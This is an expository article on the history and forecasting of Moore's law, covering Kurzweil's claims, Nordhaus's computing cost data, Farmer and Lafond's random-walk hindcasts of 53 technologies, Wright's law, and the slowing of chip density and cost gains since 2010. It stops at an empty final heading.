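The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis give a more careful account of why computing grew exponentially for so long. They argue that chips, whole computers and the market for them had to grow together. Faster chips are of little use in a computer with slow memory or poor cooling, and faster computers are of little use without enough work to do. Chipmakers also need more customers, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. At unchanged prices, the market must at least double in the same time to pay for it.

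For users, Denning and Lewis derive the growth from imitation. If each of n users persuades others at a rate a, and there are N possible users, then

dn/dt = a × n × (1 − n/N).

The solution is the logistic S-curve, with N as its ceiling. Companies prolong the growth by switching to a new technology when the old one nears its ceiling. Denning and Lewis cite executives, such as Andy Grove of Intel, who planned for these switches.

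The move to multicore chips shows how the levels depend on each other. Amdahl's law limits how much additional cores can speed up a fixed job, but users with more cores often take on more data. If 90 percent of a job is parallel and that part grows with the number of cores, 256 cores can do about 230 times as much work in the same time (0.1 + 0.9 × 256). The move therefore depended on users who had that much data to process.

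This account gives reasons to doubt that the law covers technology in general. A chip consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and shrinking them lets the chip do more of the same thing. Cars can't be improved this way. Doubling the best fuel economy six times would give a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon, and no engineer knows how to build one.

Denning and Lewis still expected computing to grow exponentially for decades. Their equation explains why one technology grows and then levels off, but not where the next one comes from. A series of S-curves forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale only if each new technology raises the ceiling by the same factor in the same time. The line bends upward, as Kurzweil claims, only if the factors grow or the intervals shrink, and four past successions do not guarantee either.

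### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's answer

In 2002 Tuomi argued that none of the popular versions of Moore's law had ever been valid, so the law could not be about to end. He saw no well-defined data that could show computing power growing exponentially, because computing power depends on the task. Even on a crude measure, millions of instructions per second, Intel's processors took more than three years to double in speed during their first decade, and their ratings did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982.

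Prices also fell at an irregular rate. In one set of estimates that Tuomi used, the quality-adjusted price of a desktop computer took 50 months to halve between 1976 and 1989, 28 months in the early 1990s, and 24 months in the late 1990s. Another economist's estimate for 1995 to 2000 implied a halving time of 53 months. Software also used up much of the gain in hardware performance. Moore complained that many tasks took longer on his new Pentium with Windows 95 than on his older, slower machine.

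Kurzweil published a reply, and Tuomi responded to it. Kurzweil had already made his main defence in the 2001 essay, where he argued that any single technology has limits, but that the trend appears in speed per dollar across all of them. This is a fair answer to the complaint about irregular progress in chips. Tuomi's first set of prices even shows the acceleration that Kurzweil claimed.

The objection about measurement is harder to answer, because Kurzweil needs a single scale for machines built a century apart. The 1890 tabulator could count punched cards but could not subtract, multiply or divide, so its speed in calculations per second depends partly on what is counted as a calculation.

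### Nordhaus and the break in the 1940s

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, tried to build such a scale. His unit is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated early machines by how fast they could add, and later ones by formulas and standard test programs, then linked the ratings. As a check, a colleague had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion according to the linked ratings.

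By this measure, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, but almost none of the fall came before the Second World War. The break in the trend most likely came in 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data nearly as well. The table converts Nordhaus's rates into halving times and compares them with the doubling times from Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | Time for cost to halve (Nordhaus) | Time for speed per dollar to double (Kurzweil's formula) |
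|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 115 years | 3.1 years (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Nordhaus's rates and Kurzweil's formula agree surprisingly well for the electronic age as a whole. From 1945 to 2006, the rates add up to 41 doublings and the formula to 38. Kurzweil was therefore right that rapid improvement began well before the chip and continued through several technologies.

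Nordhaus's data do not fit Kurzweil's claim of steady acceleration, however. Progress slowed for four decades, sped up sharply around 1985, and then slowed a little. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

Kurzweil's claim fits Nordhaus's data less well in the early period. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 means roughly 10,000-fold growth, while Nordhaus's rates give about 12-fold, nearly all of it after 1945. The early data are weak, since only 12 of the 32 technologies that Nordhaus found from before 1940 had reasonably reliable prices and speeds, and estimates for early machines could differ threefold. But threefold errors at both ends would account for only a factor of nine in a gap of more than 800-fold. Nordhaus also included running costs, which Kurzweil's measure seems to leave out, and this may explain part of the rest.

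### Choosing the machines afterwards

Kurzweil plotted famous computers, and computers usually become famous by being better than earlier ones. Plotting only the best machines is legitimate if the selection rule is clear, and Moore did much the same with chips. But fame is a loose rule that leaves room to choose which machines to include.

In one of Nordhaus's comparisons, an IBM supercomputer listed in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Two years of progress explain roughly a threefold difference, so machines of the same date could differ about tenfold in cost per unit of performance.

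Selection cannot have created the exponential growth, because a factor of ten hardly matters on a chart that spans 14 powers of ten, but it can greatly change the growth rate over short periods. Doubling every two years from 1950 to 1966 means 256-fold growth. Changing the figure at one end by a factor of ten would make the doubling time as short as 1.4 years or as long as 3.4. Fitting a curve through several machines reduces the uncertainty, but the shortening of the doubling time from three years to two to one is much less certain than the overall rise.

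The list of paradigms also depends on how the history is divided. Nordhaus divides it into seven stages, including one for relays that lasted only from 1939 to 1944. Someone else could count vacuum tubes, transistors and chips as a single electronic technology. There would then be only one major shift, in the 1940s, which is weak evidence that another will follow.

Kurzweil could not have chosen the data that came after 2001. His formula implies that speed per dollar would grow about two-million-fold between 2000 and 2022. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he forecast a billionfold gain over the next 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months.

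Coyle and Hampton (2023) report in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the performance of ordinary processors on standard tests has risen only about 100-fold since 2000. To stay on Kurzweil's curve, a processor that cost $400 in 2000 would have had to cost two cents in 2022. However, for the years from 2000 on, Kurzweil changed his unit to the simpler calculations needed to imitate connections between neurons, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper. Allowing for a hundredfold saving raises that price to $2.

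Measuring only ordinary processors understates the progress, because much computing has moved to graphics processors and to rented machines in data centres. Coyle and Hampton include these and find that the cost of computation continued to fall rapidly. But the fall has slowed since the mid-2010s, when the doubling time should have dropped below a year according to Kurzweil's formula.

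## A test on 53 technologies: how well exponential trends forecast

Kurzweil and Nordhaus measured past progress in computing, but a forecaster must guess how long an exponential trend will last. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well such trends can be forecast. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Then they ran thousands of hindcasts, giving their method only the data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with the costs that followed.

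They used the name Moore's law for a much broader claim, that the cost of any improving technology falls exponentially at a rate specific to that technology. This section calls that claim the time trend, to avoid confusion with the doubling of transistor counts.

### Costs as a random walk with drift

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. In the model, y changes each year by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

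y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, is the volatility. A drift of −0.10 means costs fall by about 10 percent in a typical year and halve in about seven years. The table gives Farmer and Lafond's estimates for a few technologies.

| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Time for cost to halve | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 1.4 years | 0.24 |
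| DRAM | 37 | −0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 1.2 years | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 7 years | 0.15 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | 35 years | 0.08 |

Forecasters more often fit a straight line to the logarithms of cost and treat a bad year as a temporary departure from it. In a random walk, a bad year shifts the whole future path, so the forecaster starts from the logarithm of the latest cost, not from the fitted line, and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead.

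With m yearly changes to learn from, the estimated drift is the total change in y divided by m. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate however well the forecaster knows the drift. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to the horizon. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the period covered by the data, and at longer horizons the error in the drift matters more.

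Shocks can also carry over. A shortage of silicon that starts in autumn raises average costs in two calendar years. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock return the year after, which changes the variance to

K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ].

At their preferred θ of 0.63, the variance of long-range forecasts based on long records is about 1.9 times what the simpler formula gives, so the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide.

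### Six years of data, ten years ahead

Suppose a product costs $100, $85, $65, $60, $45 and $40 in six successive years. The drift is the natural logarithm of 40/100, divided by five, or −0.183, which means the cost falls by about 17 percent a year. The volatility, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, is 0.092. The cost fell to 0.4 of its starting value in five years, so ten more years at the same rate would multiply $40 by 0.4 twice, giving a central forecast of $6.40.

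The width of the range depends on τ + τ²/m, which is 10 + 100/5 = 30, and carry-over raises this to about 51. The standard error is 0.092 × √51, or about 0.65. Because the volatility is estimated from only five changes, the range is based on Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution. A 95 percent range extends 2.78 standard errors each way, or 1.81 in logarithms. That is a factor of about six in either direction, which gives a forecast cost between $1.05 and $39.

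The data show a 60 percent fall in five years but barely rule out a decade with no progress. The formula is only approximate for records this short. Twenty yearly changes with the same drift and volatility would narrow the range to between $2.40 and $17.

Because the range is symmetrical in logarithms, the cost could end up $33 above the central forecast but only about $5 below it. This skew makes the average cost higher than the central forecast, which is a median. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* reports the same problem with a related method, whose forecasts had little bias in logarithms but overstated the savings in money.

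### How the hindcasts turned out

Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes, as in the example, because this let them make more forecasts. They made 6,391, up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool errors across products that improved slowly and steadily and products that improved quickly and erratically.

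The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Without carry-over, though, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors at almost every horizon, as well as their distribution. But Farmer and Lafond chose that value because it matched, so the agreement on the overall size of the errors is not an independent test. Estimates of θ from the individual series average only about 0.25, which is inconsistent with the pooled errors. Something besides carry-over probably made the forecasts worse, perhaps occasional changes in the drift.

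Varying the amount of data gives better evidence that rates of progress are steady. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond raised m, the amount of past data used for each forecast, from 4 to 16. If rates of progress changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse.

At long horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference could be chance, but beyond that there is some evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic. In a later test on energy technologies, by contrast, central forecasts of 2019 costs from both data-based methods and experts were too high for five of six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* The page suggests that new climate policies may have sped up progress.

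Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar panel prices. From 33 yearly price changes, they expected prices to keep falling by about 10 percent a year, with a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. That probability is useful to an investor, and a straight trend line alone does not provide it.

### What Moore's points would have justified

Moore's 1965 graph had four points for actual chips, which probably had 7, 18, 34 and 58 components. The three yearly changes in the natural logarithm of these counts have a mean (the drift) of 0.705 and a standard deviation (the volatility) of 0.21. Ten more years at that drift would give about 67,000 components, close to Moore's forecast of 65,000.

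Three changes are too few to estimate volatility. Farmer and Lafond's method needs at least four, and applying the formula to three gives a 95 percent range from a few dozen components to more than 100 million. A more generous approach is to treat the volatility as known and use the 0.24 that they found for transistor costs, which is close to the scatter in Moore's own points. The table gives the resulting margins as the factor by which the outcome could be above or below the central forecast. The last column shows what the margins would have been with 37 yearly changes, as in the transistor cost series.

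| Years ahead | Growth if the count doubles every year | Margin with 3 yearly changes | Margin with 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 49 | 9.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 1,600 | 35 |
| 35 | about 34 billion-fold | 280,000 | 200 |

The points justified a forecast of between about 1,400 and 3 million components for 1975. The actual count was about 32,000. Under the model, Moore had roughly a one-in-four chance of coming within a factor of two, so he was somewhat lucky. He also knew things the model leaves out, such as how closely manufacturers could already place transistors, which may have justified more confidence than the points alone.

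The same points would have justified very little confidence in a forecast for 2000. Even with the 37-change record, the margin of error at 35 years is a factor of 200 in either direction, or more than seven doublings. A date read off such a line is therefore uncertain by more than seven doubling times each way, even if the trend holds.

### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, who ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, had proposed a different rule in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on X, the total number of units produced so far:

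cost = a × X^(−b).

Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). People often explain this as learning by doing, in which workers and managers find better methods as they gain experience. If that is the cause, calendar time has no effect of its own.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two rules and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law forecast best, and the time trend was nearly as accurate. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules; beer, for example, was easy to forecast. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

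The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, X = X₀ × e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes

cost = a × X₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt).

This is the time trend with a drift of −bg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures for transistors. Cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate g of 0.58 a year, and b was 0.85, so each doubling of production cut the cost by 44 percent. These values give a drift of −0.49, close to the measured drift of −0.50. We cannot tell from data like these whether time or production lowered the cost.

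Fluctuations in yearly production could separate the rules, but adding up the years smooths them out. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this:

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in yearly production × tanh(g/2).

In an industry that grows by 10 percent a year, cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as yearly production, so it rises at a fairly steady rate over time.

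When they repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using random-walk versions of both rules, Wright's law was again only slightly better. They also gave it an advantage by assuming that future production was known. In practice, someone who uses Wright's law to forecast the cost in a particular year must first forecast production, which adds another source of error.

### If production stops growing

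The two rules give very different forecasts once production stops growing. If transistor makers had held yearly output constant for ten years, the time trend would still predict a 145-fold fall in cost. Cumulative production would have grown only 5.4-fold, so Wright's law would predict about a fourfold fall. If the factories closed, Wright's law would predict no further fall.

If Wright's law describes the cause, governments can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, and any trend that needs rising investment slows when spending falls. But causation could also run the other way, with lower prices attracting more buyers.

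Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, looked for cases in which price did not determine demand. American weapons production in the Second World War followed the needs of the battlefield. It rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative production did not grow in step with time. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car continued to fall. This counts against explaining lower costs only by the scale of current production. Using data on more than 500 products and 152 monthly series on labour productivity, they attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time.

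Our World in Data makes the stronger claim that cumulative experience drove the decline in prices, which leaves out half of the result. If the even split applied to transistors, which is only a guess, ten years of constant output would cut their cost about 25-fold, much less than the time trend predicts but much more than Wright's law does. The wartime products also differed greatly in how much they gained from experience, so the average is a poor guide to any one technology.

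Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues examine what happens as growth levels off in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*. The yearly fall in cost sped up in only 6 of 19 cases when technologies passed from accelerating to steady growth, while the fall in cost per doubling of production increased in 10 of 17. We would expect this pattern if progress follows production and doublings take longer, but with so few cases it could be due to chance.

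Production is also hard to forecast. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) compiles 120 histories of technologies whose use grew and then levelled off. Standard methods of fitting an S-curve tend to put its ceiling too low, even when 30 percent of the curve is visible. Wagenvoort corrects for this and tests the new method on the historical cases. The new method's central forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, but the 90 percent range runs from 13,000 to 470,000. Putting that range into Wright's law would give a wide range of costs too.

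### Which technologies have long records

The hindcasts cover only technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the data showed no significant fall in cost. These included crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14 percent a year. Dropping them is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond judged improvement on the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose could be excluded, and the test would then omit its worst forecasts.

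McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose for 20 years, partly because of pollution controls. The plants' efficiency followed an S-curve. The earliest plants turned less than 3 percent of the coal's energy into electricity, and the average rose more than tenfold in 80 years, then stayed at 32 to 34 percent for half a century. If efficiency had kept rising at its earlier average pace, plants would have produced more energy than their coal contained by about 2000. Even if the plants were free, electricity would still cost at least as much as the coal used to make it, and the price of coal shows no long-term trend.

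The database may also over-represent technologies that got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn of "a strong sample bias", because many of the series came from published studies of falling costs. Researchers have less reason to publish a study of a product that never got cheaper, and Our World in Data notes that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, do not follow Wright's law. This bias weakens any claim that technologies in general improve exponentially. It matters less for a forecast about transistors, whose costs had already fallen for decades, although the true chance that such a trend will break is probably higher than the hindcasts suggest.

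Cost also differs from capability. Farmer and Lafond include television sets without adjusting for improvements in picture quality. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports that measures of technical performance often grow exponentially too, at 3 to 65 percent a year. But each measure needs its own record and margin of error. None of these hindcasts covers the ability to complete a task, which some trend lines for AI systems track.

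Most of the forecasts have short horizons, and a few long series supply most of the evidence. A series of T years yields about T²/2 forecasts, so the six longest series account for more than half of the 6,391 forecasts, and American milk accounts for a fifth. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight, or dropping half of them at random, did not change the overall pattern. But only nine of the 53 series are long enough for even one 20-year forecast, and only the milk series is long enough for horizons of 35 years or more.

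## Chips since 2010: how far the doubling has slowed

Moore's law no longer holds at its 1975 pace, though the size of the shortfall depends on what is measured. Transistor counts on the largest AI processors still double in a little over two years. Their transistor density has taken about three years to double, and a leading industry roadmap implies about seven from now on. New process nodes arrive roughly every three years instead of every two, and each brings a smaller gain. The cost per transistor, the quantity Moore started from, has fallen slowly in recent years, if at all.

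### Transistors per chip

Koomey's finding that Moore's law is slowing comes from a processor database built with colleagues at MIT and first shown in October 2026. Koomey plots the geometric mean of transistor counts for each year's CPUs from 1975 to 2025, with a fitted trend line and a line that doubles every two years. The announcement says the data prove a slowdown, but gives no doubling time. The fitted line assumes a constant growth rate, so evidence of a slowdown has to come from recent years falling below the earlier pace.

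Our World in Data, by contrast, still lists an article whose title says Moore's law has accurately predicted transistor counts for 50 years. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of chips. Koomey averages over a year's CPUs, so a manufacturer that releases many small, cheap processors lowers the average without affecting the record. Moore's 1975 graph showed only the most complex chips, so record-holders are the fairer test of his forecast.

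NVIDIA's processors have been among the largest since 2010. The table compares Fermi, from that year, with Rubin, and assumes that each of Rubin's two pieces of silicon measures about 800 square millimetres.

| Quantity | Fermi, 2010 | Rubin, 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | 3 billion | 336 billion | 2.4 years |
| Transistors per piece of silicon | 3 billion | 168 billion | 2.8 years |
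| Transistors per square millimetre | 5.7 million | about 210 million | 3.1 years |

A doubling every two years would have produced a package with about 770 billion transistors, more than twice as many as Rubin has. Even Rubin's count depended on using more silicon. Fermi's chip measured 529 square millimetres, and a lithography machine can expose at most about 860 at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that NVIDIA switched to two pieces as its chips approached this limit. NVIDIA can join more pieces, but each one adds to the cost. Increasing chip size, one of the three causes of growth that Moore identified in 1975, has therefore nearly reached its limit, at least for a single piece of silicon.

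### Density and the wait for the next node

Intel took a little over two years to move from its 32-nanometre node to 22 nanometres, and two and a half to reach 14 nanometres in 2014. It planned to have 10-nanometre chips in 2016 but did not sell them in volume until 2019. Intel had tried to raise density 2.7-fold in one step, from about 37 million to 101 million transistors per square millimetre. It still used an older ultraviolet light source that required several exposures to print the finest layers, and too few of the chips worked.

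A 2.7-fold gain in five years is a doubling every three and a half years. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and NVIDIA, already had a process of similar density in mass production in 2018. Intel was therefore responsible for part of its delay, and judging the industry by Intel alone would exaggerate the slowdown.

Manufacturers now typically introduce a new node every three years and improve it annually until the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. TSMC, for example, introduced its first 3-nanometre process in 2023 and improved versions in 2024 and 2025. TSMC's 2-nanometre process is in mass production in 2026, according to Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*.

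Nothing on a 2-nanometre chip measures 2 nanometres. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) calls node names like this marketing and recommends two other measures, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates and the height of a standard cell. Standard cells are the small blocks that designers assemble into processors, each containing a logic gate or similar circuit. Gate spacing largely determines a cell's width, so multiplying it by cell height gives a unit of area that tracks logic density well.

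imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing technology with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others, has published both numbers for generations up to 2038. In the names after N2, the A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre.

| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing × cell height (nm) | Unit area (nm²) | Density gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 × 132 | 6,336 | |
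| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 5,175 | 22 percent |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 4,116 | 26 percent |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 3,360 | 23 percent |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 2,688 | 25 percent |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 1,950 | 38 percent |

In the 1990s, each new node doubled density. These five steps together raise it 3.2-fold in 12 years, or a doubling about every seven years. Most of this slowdown comes from smaller density gains per node rather than longer gaps between nodes.

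The plan may also be optimistic. Intel's competing process, 18A, has a gate spacing of 50 nanometres and a cell height of at least 160 nanometres, so its unit area is about a quarter larger than imec's figure for N2. Mujtaba describes another 2026 version of the roadmap, which puts A3 in 2040. He notes that its dates mark the end of development rather than the start of production. If the 2040 date is right, density would take more than eight years to double.

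Density rises more slowly for whole chips than for their logic, because the memory on them has nearly stopped shrinking. In slides from January 2026, John Hennessy of Stanford University shows this memory falling behind logic, with caches taking up 33 percent of one Intel processor core and memory taking up 44 percent of an early Google AI chip. If a new node halved the area of everything except memory, the Intel core would shrink to about two-thirds of its old area (0.33 + 0.67/2), and its overall density would rise by only 50 percent. The Google chip's density would rise by 39 percent.

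TSMC advertises only about 15 percent more density for its 2-nanometre process than for the 3-nanometre version of two years earlier. The figure is for a chip that mixes logic, memory and analogue circuits. At that rate, density would take about ten years to double.

### Cost per transistor

Flamm estimates that manufacturing costs per transistor fell by an average of 20 to 30 percent a year while the old pattern lasted. In *Has Moore's Law Been Repealed?* (2017), he writes that this decline seemed to have slowed and the other benefits of new nodes seemed to have weakened. The historian Chris Miller reaches a similar conclusion about the decade to the early 2020s, writing in *Are we reaching the limits of Moore's Law?* that the decline in cost per transistor had "slowed or even stalled".

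Manufacturers rarely publish their costs, so estimates for the newest nodes are uncertain. On the imec roadmap, density doubles every seven years, or grows by about 10 percent a year. By Flamm's identity for the cost per transistor, transistors then get cheaper only if the cost of a square centimetre of working silicon rises more slowly than that. By Mack's figures, this cost rose by about 10 percent a year in the decade before 2015. If it kept rising at that rate and density followed the roadmap, a transistor in 2038 would cost about the same as one in 2026.

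Manufacturers of simple products have little reason to pay for the newest processes. *Too cheap to matter* (Friday, Roussilhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips costing less than a dollar make up the vast majority of the more than 400 billion sold each year. Many are made with decades-old processes, in factories that need little further investment. These chips can get cheaper, but mostly because the factories are already paid off rather than because transistors are getting smaller.

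### Factories and researchers

In 1996 Intel was spending $1.1 billion on one new factory and $1.3 billion on another. Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law* says that people widely cited such sums as evidence that the end of Moore's law was near. By the early 2020s an advanced factory cost around $20 billion, according to Miller. That is about 17 times the 1996 cost, or a doubling every six to seven years, without adjusting for inflation. Denning and Lewis had put the doubling time at about four years, which would have brought the cost to roughly $100 billion.

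Factory machines have also become more expensive. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, recalled once thinking that a million-dollar lithography machine would be too expensive to buy. By 2003 the price had passed $10 million, which Moore said the industry could afford because each machine also processed more silicon. Miller puts the machines for today's most advanced chips at $150 million each.

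The industry can bear rising costs as long as its sales grow with them, but sales cannot outgrow the economy forever. Moore said in the same talk that the industry's revenue had grown 80-fold in 35 years. He extended that trend and found that revenue would pass world economic output in 2017.

Research costs have risen even faster than factory costs. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as

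research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip / effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a constant logarithmic rate of 35 percent a year, which means it doubled every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold in about 43 years, so research productivity fell by almost 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

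There are good objections to how Bloom and colleagues counted researchers. They divided companies' research budgets by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on expensive equipment appears as additional researchers. Chip companies also spend research money on software, on saving power and on designing many different products. If the share spent on these other goals grew, the estimate overstates how much harder it became to fit more transistors on a chip. Rival companies also duplicate each other's work, and the estimate counts all of it as necessary.

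These problems probably affect the size of the increase more than its direction. Even if only half of the research in 2014 concerned transistor counts, compared with all of it in 1971, the relevant research would still have increased ninefold. If transistor counts grew more slowly in the final years than the assumed constant rate, productivity fell further than estimated.

Each further doubling needs more researchers than the last, which Kurzweil's equations leave out. A forecaster who expects the doubling time to stay constant therefore gets no help from the broader objection that each researcher added far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971. A doubling added billions of transistors to a chip in 2014, compared with a few thousand in 1971.

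### Is Moore's law dead?

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, declared Moore's law dead when reporters asked about the high prices of new graphics cards. He said silicon wafers had become much more expensive, and buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money every year and a half. A few days later Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said the law was alive and well. He wanted Intel to increase the number of transistors in a package from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030.

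Both could be right, because Huang was talking about price and performance and Gelsinger about transistor counts. A package can hold more transistors without any of them getting cheaper. Both also had a commercial interest in their claims, since Huang's argument justified NVIDIA's prices and Gelsinger was asking investors to pay for new factories.

Gelsinger's target of a tenfold increase in eight years meant doubling every 2.4 years, which was slower than the law he was defending. In December 2023 he conceded that the industry was probably doubling closer to every three years.

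Tom's Hardware takes the shrinking cells in imec's roadmap as proof that "Moore's Law is still here", but also says that the roadmap essentially redefines the law. The distance between transistor gates stays at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5, and density rises because designers rearrange the cell's contents. The roadmap supports the claim that density will keep rising, but not that it will double every two years, and it does not cover cost.

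Engineers who expect progress to continue often agree with pessimists about how much harder it has become. imec's *Logic CMOS scaling* acknowledges that smaller dimensions no longer bring the performance gains they once did. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl". They add that customers want more chips than the industry can make, so weak demand can't explain the slowdown.

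In a study of 102 NVIDIA data-centre processors from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that peak speed doubled every 1.4 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers and every 1.7 years with 32-bit numbers, faster than transistor counts. Much of this gain came from circuits specialised for the matrix calculations in AI. With 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, peak speed doubled every 2.1 to 3.8 years, depending on the type of processor.

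Huang's law is the name for a faster trend in AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the trend is based on comparing 16-bit calculations on older chips with 4-bit calculations on newer ones. They estimate that this comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and engineers cannot keep halving the number of bits.

### Stacked chips and Huawei's τ

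If transistors can't shrink much further, manufacturers can put them on top of each other. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which currently sit side by side. imec expects manufacturers to start stacking the two in a single structure, called a CFET, in about 2033. Always Be Curious reports that in Intel's experiments, CFETs shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent. imec also wants to stack whole layers of circuits, using the newest and most expensive process only for the densest logic.

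According to Miller, Jim Keller, who has designed chips for Apple, AMD and Intel, sees a clear path to 50 times the density through new transistor shapes and stacking. That is 5.6 doublings, which would take 11 years at the old rate or about 40 at the pace of the imec roadmap. Keller is describing what engineers can build, and Miller notes that many people doubt such chips will be economical.

The Chinese company Huawei has already started to stack logic in its phones, because export restrictions keep it from buying the lithography machines needed for smaller transistors. It also proposes to judge progress by τ (tau), the signal delay along the paths that limit a chip's speed, instead of by transistor size. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), Tingbo He of Huawei describes how the company redesigned the busiest parts of a phone processor to occupy two layers of silicon. About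 50 million vertical connections between the layers let many signals avoid long horizontal wires.

Huawei's density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre in one generation, about as much as it had gained from shrinking transistors in the previous three years. If that figure is based on the chip's area seen from above, stacking could have raised it without making the transistors smaller. A chip with two full layers would have 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, fewer than before. Huawei must process and bond both layers, so a 54 percent increase in transistors does not necessarily make each one cheaper.

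Engineers had expected a stacked chip to overheat. He reports that the part that runs AI models instead used 66 percent less power than its predecessor for the same work. Most of that came from voltage, which fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Since switching power depends on the square of the voltage, this change alone cuts power by 58 percent:

1 − (0.55/0.85)² = 0.58.

The additional transistors let Huawei replace one large and two small AI cores with four large ones, each running slowly enough to use a lower voltage. Work that cannot be divided this way gained less. The main CPU core scored only 18 percent higher at full speed on Huawei's test. Another part of the chip produced 24 percent more heat per unit of area because its area shrank faster than its power use. All these measurements come from Huawei.

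It makes sense for Huawei to reduce delay (τ), since users care about speed and not transistor size. But delay has a drawback as a replacement for Moore's law. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip, whereas delay varies between circuits on the same chip, so a company could choose the value that improved most.

### Earlier predictions of the end

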